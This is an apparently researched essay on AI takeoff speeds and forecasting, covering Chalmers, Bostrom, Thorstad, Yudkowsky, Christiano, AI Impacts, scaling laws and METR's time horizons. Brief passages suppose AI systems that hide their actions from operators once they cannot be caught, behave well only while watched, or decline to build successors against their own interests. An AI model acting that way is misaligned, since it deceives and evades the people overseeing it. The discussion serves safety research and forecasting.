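Good left out the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if its users can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot improve it to reliably produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. How close AGI is to more intelligent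 systems therefore depends on how people build it, and Hanson's ems are a less promising start than a trained system.

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can make a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can make one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. He calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for enough generations of machines to reach superintelligence.

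If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to become a hundred times as intelligent. That would take more than 24 years at six months per generation, or less than a year at one week per generation. The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. To justify "within decades", Chalmers adds a separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. This would let AI+ think faster, but faster thinking does not by itself shorten a training run or an experiment.

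A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers allows two kinds:

- **Situational defeaters** include wars, accidents and shortages of energy or money.
- **Motivational defeaters** include a decision by people to stop, and a decision by an AI+ not to build a successor, perhaps because it concludes that a successor would not be in its interests.

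He thought the motivational kind most likely, though far from certain. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block such research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

The condition "absent defeaters" is broad. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the resources to use it is blurred. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, his conclusion can be true even if superintelligence is delayed for decades while factories are built. He also notes that the self-improving ability may be a narrow one, such as programming, and that other abilities will rise with it only if they are correlated with it, so rapid gains in programming may not bring similar gains in wisdom.

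### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Optimization power (*O*) is the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance (*R*) is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is almost true by definition, so the interesting claims are about how *O* and *R* change as the system improves.

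Suppose the AI does all the work itself, its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows by 1/18 a month. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of change is *I*/18, which gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, each gain makes the AI a better designer and also makes the next gain easier. The rate is then *I*²/18, and intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months. The table adds a case in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence and cancels out the designer's improvement.

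| | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I* | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change per month | 1/18 | *I*/18 | *I*²/18 |
| Intelligence after *t* months | 1 + *t*/18 | exp(*t*/18) | 18/(18 − *t*) |
| Doubles after | 18 months | 12.5 months | 9 months |
| Ten times the start after | 13.5 years | 3.5 years | 16.2 months |
| A thousand times the start after | about 1,500 years | 10.4 years | just under 18 months |
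| Infinite | never | never | at 18 months |

Bostrom's own example adds a team of people whose effort stays constant and at first equals the AI's. If the people alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, the people and the AI together double it in 7.5 months, and it still reaches infinity after 18 months.

He had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. He argued that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If constant effort produces growth proportional to the current level, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*, the case that leads to infinity. He also pointed to quick gains that the first human-level system might make. For instance, it could absorb the Library of Congress, move to more hardware, or benefit from a single software insight it had lacked.

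*Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for an online reading group on the book, includes the criticism that such reserves of hardware and reading matter can be used only once, and that developers had probably already used them up. The criticism has held up for reading matter. Developers now train language models on much of the public internet long before the models reach human level, so a new AGI will not have a large store of unread text to learn from.

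### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an exponential or faster rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond people's. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, since rapid growth usually levels off. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to the growth of the time, predicted an infinite population in 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion. Some of his critics replied that economic growth has sped up over the very long run, so a further acceleration would continue an old pattern, though the population model also extended an old pattern.

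His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses Paul Allen's phrase "complexity brake" to make a related point, that even if AI keeps improving, the problems it must solve to become more intelligent may get harder faster than it improves.

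Critics answered that diminishing returns can slow a runaway without preventing it. Thorstad's example of computer chips supports this point more than he acknowledges. He is right that Bostrom was wrong about constant effort, but his conclusion that the recalcitrance of hardware has risen does not follow. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is effort per unit of improvement, while the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling. With a doubling every two years, chips in 2014 had about three million times the capacity of those in 1971, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as much capacity as one in 1971. The effort needed for each added unit therefore fell more than 150,000-fold. If AI researchers became more productive in proportion to chip capacity, the formula would still give infinity in finite time. Attempts to measure whether research on AI itself behaves like this began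 only in the 2020s.

Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

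How much this damages the argument depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already written that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. The feedback loop needs research output, and a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, even if none of them is smarter. But a thousand researchers rarely do a thousand times as much work as one, and Yudkowsky himself ranked extra minds as the least valuable investment.

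Bottlenecks also limit growth. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest stay as they were, the whole process goes only ten times faster. Training runs, experiments and chip factories might all stay slow. This would rule out an infinite rate of progress, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of advances into a year. The physical limits that Thorstad lists, such as transistors only about ten atoms across, mostly concern hardware, while Yudkowsky's scenario relies on software. Neither Thorstad nor Yudkowsky could show how much algorithms can still improve. Thorstad suggests that today's may already be close to the best possible. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain's algorithms are nowhere near it, given that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

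Thorstad also examines the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had remarked that only a modest difference in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the first years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was yet unable to design a computer. Both points seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, though no one has refuted it.

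Thorstad concedes that the proportionality thesis may hold for a time, and that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* starts from the same criticisms and judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. The proximity claim could still hold if self-improvement went only that far. A burst that made AI ten times as good at research and then stalled would fall short of the growth implied by Bostrom's equation, but it might still take AI beyond the range that people had studied.

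### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who expects a fast takeoff can still try to predict its outcome. Yudkowsky replied to Vinge that people can predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. Deep Blue's programmers did not know what moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, which gave them good grounds to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning and would be effective.

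This kind of prediction works best when the difference in ability is large. Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available game points, while one rated 100 points above can expect only about 64%. The method is therefore more useful for superintelligence, which Vinge thought was the hardest case to predict, than for systems near the human level, which might or might not succeed at what they attempt.

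Predicting the outcome also depends on knowing the player's goal. Suppose spectators think there is one chance in ten that a vastly stronger player has taken a bribe to lose. They should then put the chance of a win at nine in ten. Their forecast won't improve if the player gets even better, because the extra skill is just as useful for losing on purpose. They can improve it only by finding out whether the player took the bribe. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Developers who train a neural network choose what to reward, but they can be wrong about what the network learns to pursue.

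Even someone who knows an agent's goal can predict only the outcomes that the goal covers. A spectator who is certain that Deep Blue will win cannot say how long the game will last, because a win in sixty moves counts for as much as a win in thirty. If a superintelligence's only goal were to raise a company's profits, people could predict that profits would rise, but not what would happen to the company's customers or rivals, which might be what they most wanted to know.

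### How an agent could trust its successor

Before a self-improving AI replaces itself with something cleverer, it needs a reason to think that the successor will serve its goals, just as the people who build the AI need a reason to think that it will serve theirs. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because if it could work them all out in advance, it would already be as clever as the successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes up this problem. Vingean reflection is reasoning reliably about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict, including a future version of oneself.

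The basic idea is for the agent to show that whatever its successor does will be good. One way to do this, in a simplified model in which agents reason by formal proof, is to build a successor that acts only when it has proved that the action serves the goal. The first agent can then approve the design without predicting any of the successor's actions, as long as it can be sure that what the successor proves is true.

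Mathematical logic limits an agent's ability to certify its successors. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons within such a system therefore cannot certify a successor that uses the same system. It can certify one that uses a weaker system, but repeating this would leave each generation able to prove less than the last, which is the opposite of what self-improvement requires.

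Looser rules of trust can fail in another way. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, with no deadline. If it may simply trust its future self, it can reason on Monday that it will press the button later, and leave it for Tuesday. If it reasons the same way every day, it never presses the button, even though each day it has what looks like a proof that it will.

Neural networks do not choose their actions by formal proof, so these results don't show that a trained AI would be unable to design a better one. Such an AI would probably have to rely on tests, as human developers do, and tests can't cover every situation that a cleverer system will meet. If it could not tell whether a successor would share its goals, it would have a reason not to build one. This is one of the motivational defeaters Chalmers allowed for. It would delay an explosion only if the AI recognised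 the problem and could influence the decision, and nobody else built the successor.

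## 2014 to 2022: Would there be warning, and could early research help?

Fallenstein and Soares were working on a problem about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, Toby Ord asked whether such work is worth doing so early. He was writing about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and AI was his main example.

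### Ord on when to do the work

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness: the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that another risk was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later tools might also have let them do the work in a fraction of the time. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

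Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a movement's course saves more effort the sooner it happens, and a skill learned at 25 can be used for longer than one learned at 50. An hour spent recruiting might bring a hundred hours of work later. Nearsightedness about the future also matters less for money, skills and supporters, since people can use them on whatever turns out to be important.

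Some research also has to happen in sequence. If making AGI safe takes five discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and needs three years, the work takes fifteen years, and hiring ten times as many people near the end won't help much. Ord called this serial depth. He was less certain of this point than of his others because he didn't know how many years ahead such research would need to start.

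In a survey that Ord used, the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. He therefore recommended putting more effort into course-setting, skills and growth over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks in later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win the subject academic respect.

This advice depends on when AGI arrives. If most of the direct research starts in 2024, researchers would have sixteen years before AGI in 2040 but only six before AGI in 2030, far too few for the sequence of five discoveries. One reader pointed out that if AI might come in ten years or in fifty, early researchers matter most in the ten-year case, because hardly anyone else will have done anything by then. Another thought that concrete problems teach people things that planning cannot, in which case early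 research would partly correct nearsightedness.

### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

Anyone who postpones the research needs a way to know when to start. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no sign short of AGI itself would be accepted by everyone as showing that the time had come. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought they held back mostly because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but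 none that would make people comfortable acting on them in the way a fire alarm does.

Yudkowsky cites experts who were wrong about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one in Chicago. Yudkowsky argues that when people can't see how to do something, it feels much the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. People outside the leading project are in an even worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed group knows, while outsiders judge by what they know themselves.

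He also thought researchers were wrong to infer from the difficulty of their work that AGI was far away. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Leading researchers always work on what is barely possible, so their work will feel hard until AGI arrives.

Yudkowsky suspected that most confident forecasts were not based on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The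 best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a new system reached about 70%. Language models reached around 90% in 2019, so the Winograd forecast probably held, but only narrowly.

Milestones don't settle the matter either, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Sometimes they are right, as with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which mainly showed that a computer could play superb chess with methods that were little use for anything else. Yudkowsky saw more general methods behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently beaten the best human Go players, but he didn't claim to know whether it meant AGI within ten years.

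He expected forecasts to stay this vague until very near the end. An estimate can be correct throughout and still give no warning. For example, someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty more rolls at the start, and should still expect twenty just before the roll that succeeds.

Yudkowsky's case against waiting doesn't require AGI to be close. He borrowed an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. He argued that anyone who says it is too early to prepare should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and when, and he had never seen one for AGI. He had also noticed, when his institute was short of money, that people who planned to donate "next year" often put it off for another year. He advised those who meant to work on AGI later to spend a couple of hours every six months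 on the best plan they could make with current technology, and to publish it even if it wasn't good enough.

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about when AGI will arrive. He accepted that people can sometimes usefully predict what a technology will do, even though they can rarely predict when it will arrive more than a year or two ahead. The lack of an alarm is therefore no evidence that near-AGI systems will behave unpredictably. But it makes the observation window harder to use, because researchers could already be in it without agreeing that they were.

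### Replies to the fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky put Wright and Fermi on his list because they were wrong, so the list can't show how often experts are surprised. Others have predicted breakthroughs too early, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Some people do see a breakthrough coming. The physicist Leo Szilard took nuclear chain reactions seriously from 1933, but such foresight helps others only if they can tell beforehand whom to believe.

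His readers also questioned a survey he had used of 352 machine learning researchers. Those asked about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave it an even chance within 44 years, while those asked about every *occupation* said 121 years. Yudkowsky thought the researchers were saying what sounded respectable. But the second group had just estimated dates for several particular jobs, and may have put the last job much later to be consistent with those estimates. Either way, the researchers can't have had a very firm view of when full automation would arrive.

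Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run future of AI, wrote the main reply. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, she pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms and doubted that alarms work mainly by making it acceptable to leave. People had also taken great care over other dangers, such as the hole in the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, without a single moment when worry became respectable. Evidence, surveys and the example of people who speak up can each have a partial effect. Another reader noted that schools drill children to respond to fire alarms, so a group could choose its own signal for AGI in advance and practise what to do.

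Events since then support part of each side's case. Yudkowsky had listed the signs that sceptics said would convince them, including an AI that seemed smart in conversation. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it seemed smart to many people. As Yudkowsky had predicted, they still did not agree that AGI was near, but public attention and work on AI safety both increased considerably.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

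The fire alarm argument is most convincing if takeoff is fast. If AI had already transformed the world economy some years before AGI, few people would need an alarm. In 2018 Christiano argued that this was likely, and proposed his economic test of a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with a few per cent now. If growth is 10, 20, 30 and 50% in successive years and then reaches 100%, output grows to more than 2.5 times its starting level in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is 3, 3, 5 and 10% and then 100%, output rises by only 23% before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff is fast. The test also gives forecasters growth rates to look for. If output is going to double during 2030, for example, and growth in 2026 is 3%, a slow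 takeoff requires growth to average about 25% from 2027 to 2029.

Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. Investors would also have a reason to build the weaker version. If it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth spending half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform the world, and collecting the profits in the meantime. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it. He thought that most technologies had developed this way and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

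In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker self-improving AIs would come first but argued that they need not have much effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). An hour before Fermi's nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. Similarly, a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one.

He also argued that gradual gains in ability can lead to sudden changes in behavior. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it misbehaving, but an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. If he is right, people could study the first AI for years and still misjudge the second, so a long observation period would help less than it seems.

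Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. Laws and slow institutions limit how quickly anyone can use a new technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when trials and approval take most of the time. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. The criticism is fair, because if AI improved gradually for years without doubling world output, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's definition even though researchers would have had years to study the weaker systems.

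### The chimpanzee comparison again

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used in 2013, but he still considered it weak. Human ancestors became far more capable than chimpanzees in only a few million years. But natural selection favors traits that help individuals have children, and passing on knowledge does little for the individual who passes it on. The ability to build a civilization could therefore increase suddenly as a side effect of selection for other things. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

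In *continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided this answer into two claims and doubted both. He assigned a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favored culture all along, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He doubted the first because culture may be of little use until other abilities are good enough. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long a skill lasts. He doubted the second because developers might overlook a simple idea for years while computing power accumulated, and then make a great advance when somebody found it.

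Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that evolution had never been selecting for culture, whereas even clumsy developers do select for useful AI. A physicist who turns to abstract algebra may learn it very fast, but only because he has spent years on physics. This kind of reply did not persuade Yudkowsky. He said that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans prove that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can make almost every field accessible at once, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

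Neither side could rule out the other's scenario. Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Ngo added that even Christiano's slow takeoff was much faster than any mainstream forecast, so settling the dispute might change safety research less than people supposed.

### How often technology jumps

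Christiano had appealed to the history of technology, and Grace and others at AI Impacts collected evidence about it. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, greatly expanded up to 2020) looked for sudden jumps in technological trends. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and followed up those for which they could find data. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Because they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, their figures are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

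They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke an established trend, because a point in a sparse or noisy record can lie far from the trend line without being very surprising.

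They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, which came from 63 events. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
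| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
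| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common. She also found that sharp changes in the rate of progress, which occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, nearly always coincided with a jump. A jump in AI might therefore be a sign of faster progress to come.

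Several jumps came from steady progress towards a threshold. Planes got faster every year from 1903, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and by then planes were much faster than ships. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace thought that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this. AI research might have a similar threshold, reached when AI takes over the last step that people were slowing down. Observers who measured each step separately would have some warning.

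How surprising a jump looks also depends on the trend people expect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But those ships had grown along something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic trend did not hold, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. People who model AI growth have little reason to trust a hyperbola for longer than the shipbuilders could have.

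The study included two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten or more years' progress. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two earlier years of results. This is weak evidence that AI in general advances smoothly, and weaker evidence about AGI. Ten years is also a high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. A new model three years ahead of its trend would not have counted as a jump in this study, but it could remove most of a three-year observation window.

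Yudkowsky's side has a further objection to relying on trends, which is that it is hard to know what a given point on a trend line means in practice. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that a steady line on a graph will often continue for another year or two. But even if a chess program's rating rises by the same amount every year, the year it first beats the world champion will still feel like a sudden change.

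### What to study before AGI exists

In a slow takeoff, researchers can learn from systems that are already important but not yet overwhelming. To start before such systems exist, they have to guess what kind of system AGI will be. In 2016, Christiano proposed one possibility, "prosaic AGI", which developers would build with known methods, such as training larger neural networks, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment means trying to make such AGI do what its makers intend.

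This is a partial answer to nearsightedness, because it gives researchers a specific kind of system to study. They can propose a training method, try it on small models and ask whether it would still work if the models were far more capable. Christiano's argument required only that AGI might be prosaic and that, if so, it could arrive fairly soon, with little time to prepare. If AGI turned out to depend on a new idea, some of the work would be wasted, as Ord had warned.

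Prosaic AGI could still come with a fast takeoff. Neural networks might improve gradually and then cross a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky described. Researchers could then learn about the training methods from experiments on weaker models, but might not learn what happens after the threshold. Researchers still dispute how far such lessons carry over. Someone who expects both a fast takeoff and an unfamiliar kind of AGI has little to experiment on, and has to rely on theory that doesn't depend on the AGI's design, such as the work on Vingean reflection.

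In a 2022 post, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that takeoff speed also affects how people who worry about AI should see their job. In a fast takeoff, the danger would never look much more obvious than it did when he wrote, so few others would work on it and these people would have to do most of the research themselves. They could simply pick the technical problems that need solving and try to solve them.

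In a slow takeoff, many of the problems will show up first in commercial systems, and companies will assign far more researchers to them than the early researchers could. Early work on a fault that every customer will notice is therefore likely to be redundant. Shlegeris thought early researchers should look for problems that later ones would neglect, which means predicting which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when. An AI that behaves well only while its operators could catch it misbehaving is a good candidate, because during that time it would look like a success to its makers.

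## 2020 to 2026: What trends in AI let forecasters predict, and what they missed

Following Shlegeris's advice to look for problems that later researchers will neglect requires some idea of what future models will be able to do. Since 2020, developers have been able to forecast a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, accurately before they train it, but people most want to know which tasks the model will be able to do.

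### Scaling laws

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers score the model by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

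In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls very regularly as developers use more computing power, provided they divide it sensibly between a larger network and more text. It is roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is computing power. Ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase takes another 11% off what is left. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula:

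*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes a similar amount of computing. DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

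These forecasts are little help in predicting any particular skill, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the probability a model gives those answers rises from 1% to 99%, the model has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by less than 0.00005. A drop that small would not be noticeable on a graph of the loss, and nobody could have predicted it from the formula.

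### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described this contrast in 2022, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. They also pointed out that people can ask a language model for almost anything, so its developers may not discover a harmful ability until after they release it.

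Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On many of the tests, models scored no better than chance until training used about 10²² or 10²³ arithmetic operations, and then improved quickly.

Much of this suddenness comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Its success rate on whole answers rises to 35% at 90% accuracy per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Below 60% accuracy per step, it would almost never succeed. Someone who looked only at whole answers would see almost no progress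 for years and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy per step rose steadily.

Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo tested it in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option above all the others. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters it got wrong, the leap became a smooth rise. Harsher scoring also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

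This suggests that forecasters can measure accuracy per step in small models and estimate when whole answers will start to be correct. But the jump in whole-task success is still real. A program with one fatal bug doesn't work, and an AI that completes nine projects in ten is far more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, than one that completes one in ten. The forecast also becomes more sensitive to error as tasks get longer. In a task with a hundred steps, 99% accuracy per step gives 37% success and 99.5% gives 61%, so an error of half a percentage point per step changes the forecast for the whole task by 24 points. And forecasters can't use this method for abilities they haven't thought to test.

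Attempts to forecast scores on particular tests have had mixed results. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data and found that task performance followed a simple trend from small models to large ones in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Forecasters have done somewhat better by ignoring training and extrapolating from the past results of finished models. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used this approach to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) fix real software bugs. They expected the best agents to reach 87% by the start of 2026, and agents with only basic tools to reach 54%. The best published score by then was about 81%, slightly below the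 forecast, while models with basic tools had already passed 70%, far more than predicted.

### METR's time horizon

Scores on a test become useless once models get nearly everything right, and a score of 81% doesn't tell most people what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure in March 2025 that avoids some of these problems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run an AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve to its results:

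chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* determines how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model has an even chance of succeeding.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures give a *k* of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person eight hours and one in eleven of those that take 40 hours. The curve is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

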